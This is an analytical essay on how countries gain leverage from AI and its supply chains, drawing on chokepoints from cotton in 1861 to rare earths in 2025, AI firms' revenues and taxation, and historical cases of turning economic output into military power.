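Rare earths are 17 metals, some of which are used in the strong magnets in electric motors, and robots need many of these motors. In April 2025 Elon Musk said that Chinese restrictions on magnets were holding up Tesla's humanoid robot. China has about half of the world's known reserves, but does 69% of the mining and 90% of the processing. Other countries could therefore mine their own ore and build refineries, though Akimitsu estimates that it takes a decade or more to go from discovering a deposit to producing from it.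 Construction alone takes four to five years. Magnets without rare earths are roughly a tenth as strong, and recyclers collect fewer than 5% of old magnets.

Gallium, a metal used in some chips, scores higher on the index but would be easier to replace. Aluminium ore contains small amounts of it. Western countries refine about a third of the world's alumina, the intermediate product, and throw away almost all the gallium. They could recover it by adding equipment to existing plants. German, Hungarian and Kazakh producers used to make gallium but stopped when cheaper Chinese supplies appeared.

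Electricity is mostly a domestic problem for the United States. A new power station there typically waits about five years for a grid connection, and new transmission lines can take four to eight years to build. Foreign governments can do little to lengthen these delays, but countries with spare electricity can offer to host American companies' data centres.

A supplier of minerals can do far more damage by refusing to sell than by raising its price. If gallium makes up 0.01% of a chip's cost, a tenfold price increase raises that cost by only 0.09%, but without gallium the factory can't make the chip. Because gallium is such a small part of the cost, buyers who want an alternative can afford to pay a new supplier ten times the Chinese price. But investors may hesitate to fund a new plant, because China could cut its price again once the plant opened.

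### Cotton in 1861

In 1858, Senator James Henry Hammond of South Carolina declared that "Cotton is King" and predicted that England would collapse if it went three years without cotton from the American South. When the southern states left the Union and formed the Confederacy in 1861, they expected Britain's need for cotton to make it recognise them as an independent country.

The American South supplied most of Britain's raw cotton. In 1860, 77% of British cotton imports came from the United States and 17% from India. About a fifth of the English population depended directly or indirectly on the cotton industry, according to an estimate in *Chapter X. King Cotton*, part of a 1925 history by E. D. Adams.

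The Confederate government left the embargo to its states. Louisiana banned shipments into New Orleans after 10 October 1861 and burned cotton that had already arrived, as American Heritage's *The South's Mighty Gamble On King Cotton* recounts. The Union navy was also blockading southern ports, so it is impossible to say exactly how much of the cotton shortage the embargo caused.

The South's bumper crops weakened its leverage over Britain. Growers harvested a record crop of nearly four million bales in 1860 and had shipped almost all the exports by April 1861. British mills had also made more cloth than they could sell, and by December 1861 they had enough in stock for about eight months. Manufacturers and merchants had little reason to demand intervention while scarcity was raising the value of their stocks. Liverpool's cotton speculators feared that a war with the Union would end the shortage.

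The shortage became severe in 1862. From December 1861 to May 1862, Britain received 11,500 bales of American cotton, less than 1% of the amount a year earlier. In December 1862 about 284,000 people in the cotton districts were on public relief, compared with 48,000 in normal times. Private charities were helping 236,000, some of whom probably also received public relief. Yet according to Adams, who thought the workers sympathised with the North, neither mill owners nor workers put serious pressure on the government to change its policy.

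Britain did come close to intervening that autumn. Jones's *Union and Confederate Diplomacy During the Civil War* describes how Prime Minister Lord Palmerston and his foreign secretary considered proposing a peace based on southern independence. Confederate victories had convinced them that the Union couldn't win, and they wanted to stop the slaughter and limit the harm to Atlantic trade. Palmerston decided to wait for another Confederate victory, but in September the Union army stopped the Confederate advance at Antietam. The cotton shortage may have made mediation more attractive, but it wasn't enough to make Britain mediate.

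Recognising the Confederacy would also have been a poor way for Britain to get cotton. The Union had warned that recognition would mean war, and British ships would then have had to break the blockade. John Bright, a member of Parliament and a mill owner, doubted that cotton was worth a war. The South was asking Britain for a major concession but couldn't guarantee that the cotton would arrive.

British industry meanwhile adapted to Indian cotton, which had shorter fibres, more dirt and seeds that were hard to remove. *Necessity Is the Mother of Invention* (Hanlon, 2015) uses patents to trace the adaptation, and an earlier draft (Hanlon, 2014) gives the details. Before the war, machines for removing seeds and dirt accounted for 4–6% of patents in cotton preparation and spinning. Their share rose above 15% during the war, then fell back to 6% by 1867. Engineers modified existing cleaning machines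 within a year or so, but new machines for removing seeds took until 1863 or 1864. One manufacturer received orders to alter at least 1,085 machines. Waste from spinning Indian cotton fell by 19–30% between 1862 and 1868.

Prices support Hanlon's argument that these inventions made Indian cotton more useful. Indian cotton became cheaper relative to American cotton when the war began, as expected when it became relatively more plentiful. From late 1862 its relative price recovered, though it was still plentiful. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton, which inventors mostly ignored, stayed cheap relative to American cotton.

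Despite the adaptation, the industry's output fell by as much as half. Nor did the adaptation permanently displace American cotton, the way synthetic nitrate and indigo displaced natural supplies. The South later regained three-quarters of the world export market, but by then the Confederacy no longer existed. It had given up export income when it most needed money for weapons and when the blockade was still weak. In 1860 cotton had earned 58% of all American export income, and a much larger share of the South's. *Rebelling Against the King* (Leiner, 2014) documents opposition to the embargo among southerners.

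### Oil in 1973 and 1974

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel to recover land it had occupied in 1967. Arab oil exporters, who produced about a third of the world's oil, announced that they would cut output every month until Israel withdrew. They also stopped selling to the United States, which was sending Israel weapons, and to the Netherlands. By December they had cut output by about a quarter, and oil supplies outside the communist countries had fallen by about 9%.

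The exporters couldn't control where oil went after they sold it. Oil companies sent more non-Arab oil to the two countries under embargo and more Arab oil elsewhere, which spread the shortage. The United States had bought only about 5% of its oil directly from Arab exporters. The production cuts did more damage than the embargo because they raised the price for everyone. The official price of Gulf oil rose from $3.01 a barrel in early October to $11.65 in January.

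Some governments changed their public positions within weeks. On 6 November the nine members of the European Community called on Israel to end its occupation and referred to the legitimate rights of the Palestinians. The exporters then exempted all of them except the Netherlands from the next cut. Japan, which got nearly half its oil from Arab countries, said on 22 November that it might reconsider its policy towards Israel, and in December the exporters reclassified it as a friendly country. These statements required little of the governments that made them, and they didn't get Israel to end its occupation.

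The United States kept supporting Israel but also pushed for a settlement. In January 1974 it brokered an Israeli withdrawal from the banks of the Suez Canal. The exporters lifted their embargo on the United States in March, although Israel still held nearly all the land. The embargo probably made American mediation more urgent, but the United States also wanted to avoid a clash with the Soviet Union and might have mediated anyway.

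A similar embargo in 1967 had failed within three months. The United States had spare wells then and raised production by almost a million barrels a day. By 1973 it was already pumping as much as it could. Arab exporters had become more powerful partly because they sold more oil, but mainly because the United States no longer had spare capacity.

The Arab exporters could also afford to continue their production cuts, because selling three-quarters as much oil at nearly four times the price brings in almost three times the income. The Confederacy earned nothing from higher cotton prices because it tried to sell no cotton. High oil prices also helped the Arab exporters stay united, although Iraq refused to join the cuts. Non-Arab exporters such as Iran kept pumping.

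High prices encouraged buyers to find substitutes, especially after the Iranian revolution caused a second shock in 1979. France built enough reactors to get about three-quarters of its electricity from nuclear power by 1990. The United States cut oil's share of its electricity from 17% in 1973 to 4% in 1985. Importers founded the International Energy Agency, whose members have to keep stocks equal to 90 days of net oil imports. New fields in the North Sea, Alaska and Mexico added to supply. Saudi Arabia's output fell from about 10 million barrels a day in 1980 to less than 4 million in 1985, and the price of oil collapsed in 1986.

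### Rare earths in 2010 and 2025

In September 2010 a Chinese fishing boat collided with Japanese coast guard ships near islands that both countries claim, and Japan arrested the captain. About two weeks later, traders reported that China had stopped shipping rare earths to Japan. At the time, China produced about 97% of the world's supply. Japan released the captain within days of the first reports, which made the case a popular example of successful coercion.

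China denied that there was an embargo, and the evidence is mixed. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston looked at Japanese port records and found no uniform drop in imports after the collision. China had also announced a deep cut in its export quotas in July, before the dispute began. Some shipments clearly stopped, but local officials or customs inspectors may have been responsible. China also put pressure on Japan in other ways, such as detaining four Japanese employees of a construction company, so it is hard to attribute the captain's release to the halt in rare earth shipments.

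The scare still led Japan's government to spend heavily on recycling, substitutes and foreign mines. In 2011 the government helped finance the Australian producer Lynas. China's share of Japan's rare-earth imports eventually fell from about 90% to about 60%. American, European and Japanese complaints to the World Trade Organization led China to abandon its quotas in 2015. But prices had collapsed after a spike in 2011, and the main American producer, Molycorp, went bankrupt in 2015. Western governments did little to preserve the new capacity, and China still dominated processing ten years later.

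The 2025 case is much clearer. On 4 April, two days after President Trump announced sweeping tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and magnets containing them. By May its magnet exports were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week because it lacked magnets, and some European suppliers stopped production lines.

China and the United States then took turns using chokepoints against each other. In May they agreed to cut their tariffs for 90 days, but the United States accused China of delaying licences and restricted sales of chip-design software and jet-engine parts. In June China agreed to speed up the licences, and the United States lifted those restrictions. In July the United States let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a less powerful AI chip made for China, and the commerce secretary linked the decision to the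 deal on magnets.

In September, Washington extended its export controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China then announced much broader rules. Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export some products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. China would decide case by case whether to license rare earths for advanced chips. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. On 30 October he met Xi Jinping, and both governments agreed to suspend their latest controls for a year. The United States also halved a separate 20% tariff on Chinese goods.

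Rare earths were only one reason for this truce, since tariffs were hurting both economies and China had stopped buying American soybeans. But the United States was now suspending some of the technology controls it had previously refused to bargain over. China had given up little to achieve this, because rare earths and magnets brought in only about 0.1% of its export earnings.

China's gains were limited and perhaps temporary. It kept its April licensing system, but the United States kept most of its chip controls. The one-year suspension was due to end on 10 November 2026, and the American rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad took effect nine days later. The United States has also begun to replace Chinese supply. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, which runs the country's main rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. Chinese price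 cuts helped to ruin Molycorp, but the guarantee means they can't easily do the same to MP Materials. The company planned to open a large magnet factory in 2028.

### How long each side can hold out

If a target has enough stocks for *m* months of normal use and loses a fraction *q* of its supply, it can carry on as usual for *m*/*q* months. With eight months of stocks and an 80% cut, it has ten months. For withholding to work, the supplier has to survive at least that long without the income, and the target has to give in before it finds a substitute. Fear can shorten the period, as in 1973, when buyers bid up the price of oil they wanted to store.

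A ban on magnets would hurt quickly, because many manufacturers keep only a few weeks' supply. Withholding AI chips would take longer to hurt, because the chips already in data centres would keep working. If a country's computing power doubles every year, losing all new chips for a year leaves it with half the computing power it would have had, but no less than it started with. Withholding lithography machines would take longer still, because chipmakers could keep using the machines they have. The Netherlands could cause trouble sooner by stopping ASML from servicing those machines.

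The holders of these chokepoints would also hurt themselves more by withholding supplies than China did. Chips made up about a third of Taiwan's exports in 2024 and a fifth of South Korea's. This dependence on one export makes both countries more like the Confederacy than China. They also rely on the United States for defence, which makes a threat to stop supplying American companies hard to believe.

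Arab oil exporters needed one another because they sold the same commodity, and a buyer could replace Saudi oil with Iraqi oil. In a supply chain, a Korean memory chip can't replace a Dutch lithography machine. If each input is essential, a country that controls one can stop production alone, though it may still need allies to withstand retaliation. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers, countries with some influence but far less than the United States or China, can preserve their choices by acting together even though none can match either country alone.

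### When a chokepoint protects its holder

How much a middle power needs such protection depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and his co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment distinguish four scenarios by how fast AI progresses and how large an advantage the best systems have over cheap ones (the "frontier premium").

| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
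| Fast progress | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

When the newest models are only slightly better than open-weight ones, a country can refuse an American demand and use an open-weight model instead, though it still needs chips. It gains more from using AI well than from bargaining over access to the newest model. Slow adoption does more harm when AI progresses quickly, because competitors abroad improve sooner.

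When the premium on the best models is large, access to them becomes valuable enough for their owner to ration. In Chokepoint World, progress is also fast, so countries left out have little time to negotiate or build their own models. One company or a small group develops systems that others can't copy, American chip controls hold, and the United States has the means and motive to restrict access, as it briefly did in June 2026. Winter-Levy and his co-authors think chokepoints are useful in almost every future but most useful in those most dangerous for middle powers.

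For most work, open-weight models currently lag by only months, so the premium is probably still modest, but it could grow. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by closing gaps in chip controls and stopping distillation. Anthropic would benefit commercially from both measures, but if its estimate is right, government policy could help make the premium large.

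A chokepoint is more likely to protect its holder if the holder asks only for continued access. An American company earns money by selling AI to South Korea, so the United States gives up little by agreeing to keep selling. The concession is closer in size to Kuwait granting housekeepers a day off than to Britain risking war for cotton. Access becomes a bigger concession when a model's main value is military. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* points out that great powers can restrict access to AI used mainly for military advantage, but must spread AI through their economies, and ideally their allies' economies, to profit from its civilian uses. Countries may therefore need a chokepoint most when they seek access to the most dangerous models, which is also when it is least likely to be enough.

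Anton Leicht, who is also at Carnegie, wants middle powers to make themselves useful to American AI. In an interview with Reed (2026), he points out that even if AI invents new medicines, somebody has to test them and build the factories. European, Japanese and South Korean companies are good at this work, and the United States would be reluctant to cut off countries that did it. He concedes that the United States would still have more leverage. It could respond to a threat over chips with tariffs or by sharing less intelligence. Such a threat would also give it a reason to rebuild its own industry and do without its allies.

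The economist Cristina Caffarra rejects the whole strategy in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (2026), warning that tying European industry to American AI companies would lead to further capture. Her objection is strong where Europe would hand over data and know-how that American companies could keep after the partnership ended, but weaker for a supplier like ASML, whose customers need new machines and regular servicing.

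Leicht's alternative is for allied democracies to build their own frontier model, at an estimated cost of $500 billion over four years. But he thinks they would need about 3 million advanced Nvidia chips, which Washington could refuse to export, and help from American coding agents. So they would need leverage over the United States to become independent of American AI.

### Whether AI could replace what others withhold

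Advanced AI might help its owner design new magnets or better lithography machines, and so stop depending on the countries that supply them now. Forethought considers a deal in which middle powers supply chips and the United States gives them access to frontier AI. Once the United States had AI far more capable than people, it might no longer need the middle powers and could break the deal.

The patents Hanlon studied show that even human inventors can respond to a shortage quickly when they only need to adjust existing machines. AI could speed up this kind of work first, while building a mine or chip factory would remain slow for longer. Suppose replacing an input takes three years of research and seven years of construction and testing. AI that made research ten times faster would cut the total from 10 years to 7.3. If robots also halved the construction and testing time, the total would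 fall to 3.8 years. Chokepoints could therefore remain useful after AI automates research but lose much of their value once machines could also build factories quickly.

Withholding chips would slow an AI-run search for replacements, but the search would continue in existing data centres. A middle power that expects its leverage to fade has a reason to exchange it early for something that lasts, such as data centres on its own territory. Forethought also suggests a far more extreme guarantee, "kill switches" that would let allies destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access. The threat might deter the United States from breaking its promise, but Forethought acknowledges that the idea is far outside current politics, and it is hard to imagine Washington agreeing to it. Data centres are already vulnerable to attack, and *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) cites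 Iran's use of drones against them.

China could also use AI to get around chokepoints. It already lacks the most advanced lithography machines, so it has more reason than the United States to try to develop substitutes, but it has less computing power to do it.

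## Who owns the machines and collects the income

A company that rents out AI earns money from foreign customers even if its government never threatens to cut them off. If the profits are large, the government can tax them and spend the proceeds on influence abroad. The profits depend mostly on how many companies compete to supply the AI.

### How a wage becomes a foreign profit

Suppose an office worker earns $40,000 a year in a job that a foreign AI agent could do, and the agent costs its supplier $5,000 a year to run. If only one company sells such agents, it can charge a little less than the wage, say $36,000, and keep $31,000. If several companies sell equally good agents, competition might push the price down to $6,000, leaving the supplier $1,000.

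In both cases the employer saves money by switching, but whether its country gains depends on the price and on what the worker does next.

| Price of the agent | Worker moves to a job that pays $25,000 | Worker finds no other job |
|---|---|---|
| $36,000 (one supplier) | −$11,000 | −$36,000 |
| $6,000 (several suppliers) | +$19,000 | −$6,000 |

*Change in the yearly income of the customer's country.*

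With one supplier, the employer saves $4,000 and the worker loses $15,000, so the country is $11,000 poorer. With several suppliers, the employer saves $34,000. That money stays in the country, where the government can tax it to compensate the worker.

Across a million such jobs, the supplying country's companies would make $31 billion a year in the first case and $1 billion in the second, before the cost of developing the model. At the American federal corporate tax rate of 21%, the country's government would collect at most $6.5 billion in the first case and $0.2 billion in the second. The same amount of labour substitution can therefore give a government a useful sum to spend abroad or almost nothing.

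Open-weight models limit what a company can charge, even if it alone has the best model. If an open model can do a job for $6,000, and the best model would save the employer $3,000 by making fewer mistakes, the employer will pay no more than $9,000 for the best model.

High prices also tend to reduce dependence, because they encourage customers to keep their workers or look for alternatives. A government that wants foreign countries to depend on its AI may prefer low prices, even though they bring in little income.

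### Whether competition will last

*Concentrating intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025) finds fierce competition among AI developers, but also cost advantages that could concentrate the market later. Training a model is expensive, while running it is relatively cheap. If a model costs $10 billion to train and $1 per task to run, a company has to charge $11 per task to break even if it sells a billion tasks, but only $2 if it sells ten billion.

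Competition can drive companies out. If two companies with identical models keep undercutting each other, the price falls to the $1 running cost and neither recovers what it spent on training. They can continue only while investors cover the losses. When one company quits, the other can raise its price.

So far the market has become more competitive. In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of its rivals, and Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, expected the market for the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly, in which one company can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. A year later, 16 developers had models better than the original GPT-4, according to a working-paper version of *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024). Users comparing answers from OpenAI's and Google's best models preferred OpenAI's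 only about 55% of the time. OpenAI had cut the cost of generating text by 92% in under 20 months, and Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding.

The market was still fairly unconcentrated in 2026, according to Akimitsu's index of model use. But a new company would find it harder to repeat xAI's rise, since spending on computing power for frontier models has roughly tripled every year. Customers' ability to switch matters too. *Artificial Intelligence markets* (OECD, 2026) notes that forecasts of large productivity gains assume users can move to the best product at low cost.

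### Large sales and small surpluses

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and an operating loss of $567 million, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The loss included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue. Price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the previous quarter, so customers received some of the benefit.

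OpenAI was further from a surplus. In 2025 it had an operating loss of $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, according to figures that *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, attributes to the journalist Ed Zitron. Anthropic's operating loss that year was about $8 billion, which brought the two companies' combined loss to about $29 billion. Some of this money paid for future models, but investors were also subsidising users, including foreign ones.

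Much of the revenue goes to the companies that supply computing power. Close to half of OpenAI's costs in 2025 were payments to Microsoft. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within a year, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). An earlier draft of its prospectus listed $518 billion, including at least $111 billion for Google and $110 billion for Amazon. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports that Anthropic would owe about 80% of that sum however little computing power it used. A company with such fixed costs has a strong reason to cut prices and fill its data centres if sales disappoint.

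Profits have been much larger where competition is weaker. Nvidia had about 98% of the market for data-centre AI chips, according to a 2024 estimate that Korinek and Vipra cite. In the year to January 2025, it made a net profit of $72.9 billion on revenue of $130.5 billion. Nvidia buys from TSMC in Taiwan and SK Hynix in South Korea, so some of what a Brazilian bank pays for an American model goes to suppliers in Asia.

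Shareholders can also gain before an AI company makes any profit, because their shares can rise in value. In one quarter of early 2026, Amazon booked more income from its stake in Anthropic than from its whole advertising business, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026). The sovereign wealth funds of Singapore and Qatar have also invested in Anthropic, and a country that rents American AI could recover some of its payments by buying shares in the companies that supply it.

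Such a stake brings income but little control. Under the structure described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders' company gets 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters through a single share with no claim on profits. A trust with no financial interest in the company elects most of the board.

### Foreign sales and who can tax them

About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese newswire item on the company's prospectus. That is about $1.5 billion. If the share was the same in the third quarter of 2026, foreign sales were running at about $23 billion a year.

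User numbers exaggerate foreign income. Nearly 90% of ChatGPT's users live outside the United States and Canada, according to estimates in Muppidi's *OpenAI's International Conundrum*. But The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay* reports that only about 5% of all users pay for a subscription, and that OpenAI sells a cheaper one in countries such as India. Advertising may not close the gap, since Pinterest earns $7.64 per user in the United States and 21 cents elsewhere.

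A government usually can't tax the profit a foreign AI company makes on sales to customers in its country. Under most tax treaties, a country can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a fixed place of business there, such as an office, and then only the profits earned through it. An AI company can serve a whole country without one, from data centres abroad. The government can add a sales tax, but local buyers will probably pay most of it.

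Some governments have instead taxed the revenue of large digital companies. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its 3% tax, and two days later Canada announced that it would drop the tax. The United States thus used its importance as a trading partner to protect its companies' income.

The US government doesn't collect much tax from AI developers yet. Companies can use past losses to reduce later tax bills, and some export income from patents, software and similar assets is taxed at about 14% instead of 21%. For now, it probably gets more tax from chipmakers and cloud companies than from developers of frontier models.

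### What Britain did with its foreign income

Britain before the First World War earned income from foreign ownership on a much larger scale. By 1914 its residents owned foreign assets worth about £4 billion, including railways, government bonds, mines and plantations. These made up roughly a third of the country's wealth and earned about £200 million a year, or 8–9% of national income. American AI companies would need foreign profits of about $2.5 trillion a year to match that share of US national income, over a hundred times Anthropic's estimated foreign sales.

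The income let Britain import more goods than it exported and still lend abroad, but most of it belonged to private investors. The income tax rate was 5.8% in 1913, so the basic tax on £200 million would have been at most £12 million, about a quarter of the navy's budget.

British governments rarely told investors where to put their money. French governments did so more often, by deciding which foreign bonds could be sold on the Paris exchange. Russia benefited from this after 1887, when the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck stopped Germany's central bank from accepting Russian bonds as security for loans. Russia turned to French lenders instead, so Germany's pressure helped bring about the 1894 alliance between Russia and France against Germany.

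France's loans also gave Russia power over its creditors. French investors had about a quarter of their foreign holdings in Russia when the Bolsheviks refused to pay the debts in 1918. A country that rents AI has less to seize because the data centres are usually abroad, but it can still block or tax the service.

During the First World War, the British government drew on its citizens' foreign wealth. From 1915 it bought or borrowed their American securities, which it sold or pledged as collateral for loans in New York. In 1916 it imposed an extra 10% tax on income from securities that owners refused to hand over. A government can therefore turn private foreign assets into a national resource, though it took a world war for Britain to do so.

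Foreigners now own far more assets in the United States than Americans own abroad, so part of the profit from an AI boom would go to them. The boom could still make the American government richer, but the government would have to tax the companies or borrow from their owners.

### Money as leverage at Suez

By 1956 two world wars had turned Britain from a lender into a borrower. In July the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal. The British government had owned 44% of the company's shares since 1875, but it couldn't use them to stop Nasser. Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt in the autumn, against American wishes.

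Britain had promised to keep the pound at $2.80, so it had to spend its dollar reserves buying pounds when others sold them. It lost $279 million in November 1956, and its reserves fell below $2 billion, which the Treasury considered the safe minimum. It also needed dollars to buy oil from the Americas because the fighting had blocked the Suez Canal. Britain wanted to borrow from the International Monetary Fund, but the United States, which had the most votes there, would not support a loan until Britain agreed to leave Egypt.

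Britain accepted a ceasefire on 6 November and announced its withdrawal on 3 December. A week later the Fund approved $1.3 billion in credit. France was less exposed because it had arranged credit from the Fund in October, before the invasion.

The United States had almost nothing to lose by refusing to help, which made its position credible. Britain could have let the pound fall, but this would have hurt the many countries that kept their reserves in pounds and might have ended the currency's international role. American leverage came from a loan that Britain needed within weeks and the US government could block. Profits at American companies would not have provided enough leverage. AI income could help a government become this kind of lender, but that government would still need borrowers with few other lenders to turn to.

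### When a company's power is its government's

A government can try to direct a company through taxes, export licences, purchases or part-ownership. Taxes raise money but give the government little say over whom the company serves. Requiring export licences lets the government block a sale, as the American government did with Anthropic's new models in June 2026, but doesn't let it force a company to sell to a particular country. Governments can also charge for licences. In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the American government 15% of its revenue from certain chip sales to China, although the US constitution forbids taxes on exports.

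A government that buys a lot from a company can threaten to stop. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic shows the limits of this threat, because Anthropic's sales to other customers grew quickly and a federal judge blocked the company's blacklisting in August 2026, as Almazora reports.

Britain's experience with oil suggests that part-ownership is a weaker tool than it looks. In 1914 Winston Churchill, then head of the navy, was replacing coal-fired ships with oil-fired ones, but Britain had plenty of coal and almost no oil. The government paid £2.2 million for 51% of the Anglo-Persian Oil Company, which had found oil in what is now Iran, and signed a long contract for cheap fuel. It could appoint two directors with a veto, but promised to use the veto only on matters such as foreign and naval policy and to leave ordinary business to the company.

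The arrangement secured fuel and later brought in a lot of tax. Between 1945 and 1950 the company made a profit of £250 million and paid Iran £90 million in royalties, according to the oil historian Daniel Yergin. The British government collected more tax from the company than Iran received for its oil. When Iranians demanded a larger share, British officials urged the company's chairman, Sir William Fraser, to offer better terms. He resisted for too long, and Iran nationalised the oil industry in 1951. Despite its majority stake, the government had not been able to make the company compromise in time, even though British foreign policy depended on it.

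The company, by then called BP, was still nearly half state-owned during the 1973 oil crisis. Prime Minister Edward Heath asked it to supply Britain in full and cut deliveries to other countries. Its chairman, Sir Eric Drake, refused, because BP had contracts with those countries and they could retaliate against its businesses there. He said he would comply if Parliament passed a law requiring it, and Heath did not pursue one.

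The rights attached to a stake can matter more than its size. In 2021 a Chinese state-backed fund bought 1% of a main subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and gained the right to appoint a director. In 2025 the American government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel but got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. China's government also has more power over companies outside the boardroom than the American government does, because companies in China can rarely challenge the government in court.

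An American AI company with many foreign customers would have reasons like Drake's to resist an order to favour its own country. It could lose contracts, and other governments could fine it or ban its products. But BP's oil fields and customers were spread around the world, while much of the computing power that American AI companies use is in the United States. The US government can therefore enforce an order more easily, provided the courts allow it.

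## How productive capacity becomes military strength

A government can tax the companies that own the machines, and it can use the machines to build weapons. A stronger military makes it riskier for other countries to refuse the government's demands and easier for the government to ignore theirs. But countries have differed widely in how much of their output they could turn into military strength, and how quickly.

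### Kennedy's thesis

In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987), the historian Paul Kennedy argued that a country's military position depends in the long run on how much it produces compared with its rivals. Technology and organisation improve faster in some countries than in others, so their relative power keeps changing. A country can grow richer and still decline as a power if others grow faster. Kennedy also warned of "imperial overstretch", in which a leading country keeps commitments that its shrinking share of world output can no longer support, and military spending draws investment away from its industry.

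In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers redux*, Kennedy (2023) admits that he was lucky with his timing. Readers in 1988 worried about Soviet arms and Japanese growth. By the end of 1991 the Soviet Union had dissolved, which fitted his account of overstretch, but Japan's long expansion had also stopped. Relative output may decide who is powerful, but it is hard to predict. Kennedy now sees China as a greater challenge to the United States than the Soviet Union or Japan was, partly because it has so many more people than America.

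He never claimed that output decides everything. *Understretch*, a chapter on the limits of economic power, quotes his warning against "crude economic determinism" and his list of other influences, which includes geography, alliances, morale and military organisation.

### Why China lost the Opium War

Britain defeated China in the war of 1839 to 1842 despite having a much smaller economy. By Maddison's estimates, China's economy was about six times as large as Britain's in 1820 and still almost four times as large in 1850. After its defeat, China had to give up Hong Kong, open five ports to British trade and pay 21 million silver dollars.

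Steamships help explain the result. The East India Company's iron paddle steamer *Nemesis* was 184 feet long but needed only six feet of water, so it could go up rivers that Chinese commanders thought no foreign ship could enter. In March 1841 it joined a small squadron that captured six forts and destroyed nine war junks during three days in the channels between Macao and Canton. Three of the squadron's men were wounded.

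At the end of the First Opium War, 14 of the 48 British ships on the Chinese coast were steamers, and the rest relied on sails. But the steamers could tow the sailing ships against wind and current, and in 1842 they helped bring a fleet up the Yangtze to Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal carried grain north to Beijing. After the British blocked the canal and the fleet reached Nanjing, the emperor's officials accepted Britain's terms.

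The Chinese government was also poor. On the eve of the war its revenue was at most 2% of national income, while Britain's was roughly 10%. Even with an economy four times as large, China would therefore have had less to spend than Britain. *Size and dynastic decline* (Sng, 2014) attributes this partly to China's size. Because emperors could not monitor distant officials, who extorted money from taxpayers, they kept official taxes low to prevent revolts. Economic growth could make matters worse by giving officials more to take. An automated economy could likewise grow enormously without strengthening a government that couldn't tax it.

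### Subtracting the cost of the population

The political scientist Michael Beckley argued in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that scholars overrate populous, poor countries because they count everything a country produces. He wanted to measure net resources, which are what remains after a country pays to feed, police and protect its people. Nobody has good records of these costs over two centuries, so he approximated net resources by multiplying GDP by GDP per head.

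The table applies his method to two imaginary countries.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 20 |
| Output per person | 10 | 40 |
| Total output | 1,000 | 800 |
| Output left if each person uses 8 | 200 | 640 |
| Beckley's measure (total output × output per person) | 10,000 | 32,000 |

Country A has the larger economy, but B has 3.2 times as much left over, and Beckley's measure gives the same ratio. The ratios match this closely only because of the numbers chosen. If each person used 5 instead of 8, B would have only 1.4 times as much left over.

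Beckley found that his measure predicted the outcomes of great powers' wars and disputes over the past 200 years better than either GDP or a standard index that combines population, troops, military spending, steel and energy. When he substituted it into recent studies by other scholars, it improved the statistical fit of most of them.

This correction only partly explains the Opium War. With Maddison's figures, it reduces China's lead over Britain in 1820 from about 6 to 1 to about 2 to 1, and leaves the two countries level by 1850. That explains how China could lose, but not why the war was so one-sided. Steamships and taxes have to account for the rest.

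Beckley's measure also depends heavily on which prices are used. At market exchange rates, the United States scored about ten times as high as China in 2024, but only about 2.4 times as high after adjusting for China's lower prices. The adjusted figure is probably the better guide to how many warships China can build, because China buys steel and hires welders at Chinese prices.

### How the United States converted its factories

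The Second World War is the best-documented case of countries turning output into arms. *The economics of World War II* (Harrison, 1998) divides the war into two periods. Until 1942, surprise and skill let Germany and Japan defeat richer countries. After their quick victories stopped, the war became a contest of production. The main Allied powers had twice the GDP of the main Axis powers in 1941, 3.1 times as much in 1944 and 5 times in 1945.

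Raymond Goldsmith, an economist at the American agency that oversaw war production, estimated how much each country made. *Resource mobilization for World War II* (Harrison, 1988) reproduces his figures.

| | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.5 | 4.5 | 20 | 38 | 42 |
| Britain | 3.5 | 6.5 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Soviet Union | 5 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 14 | 16 |
| Germany | 6 | 6 | 8.5 | 13.5 | 17 |
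| Japan | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |

*Combat munitions, in billions of dollars at American prices of 1944.*

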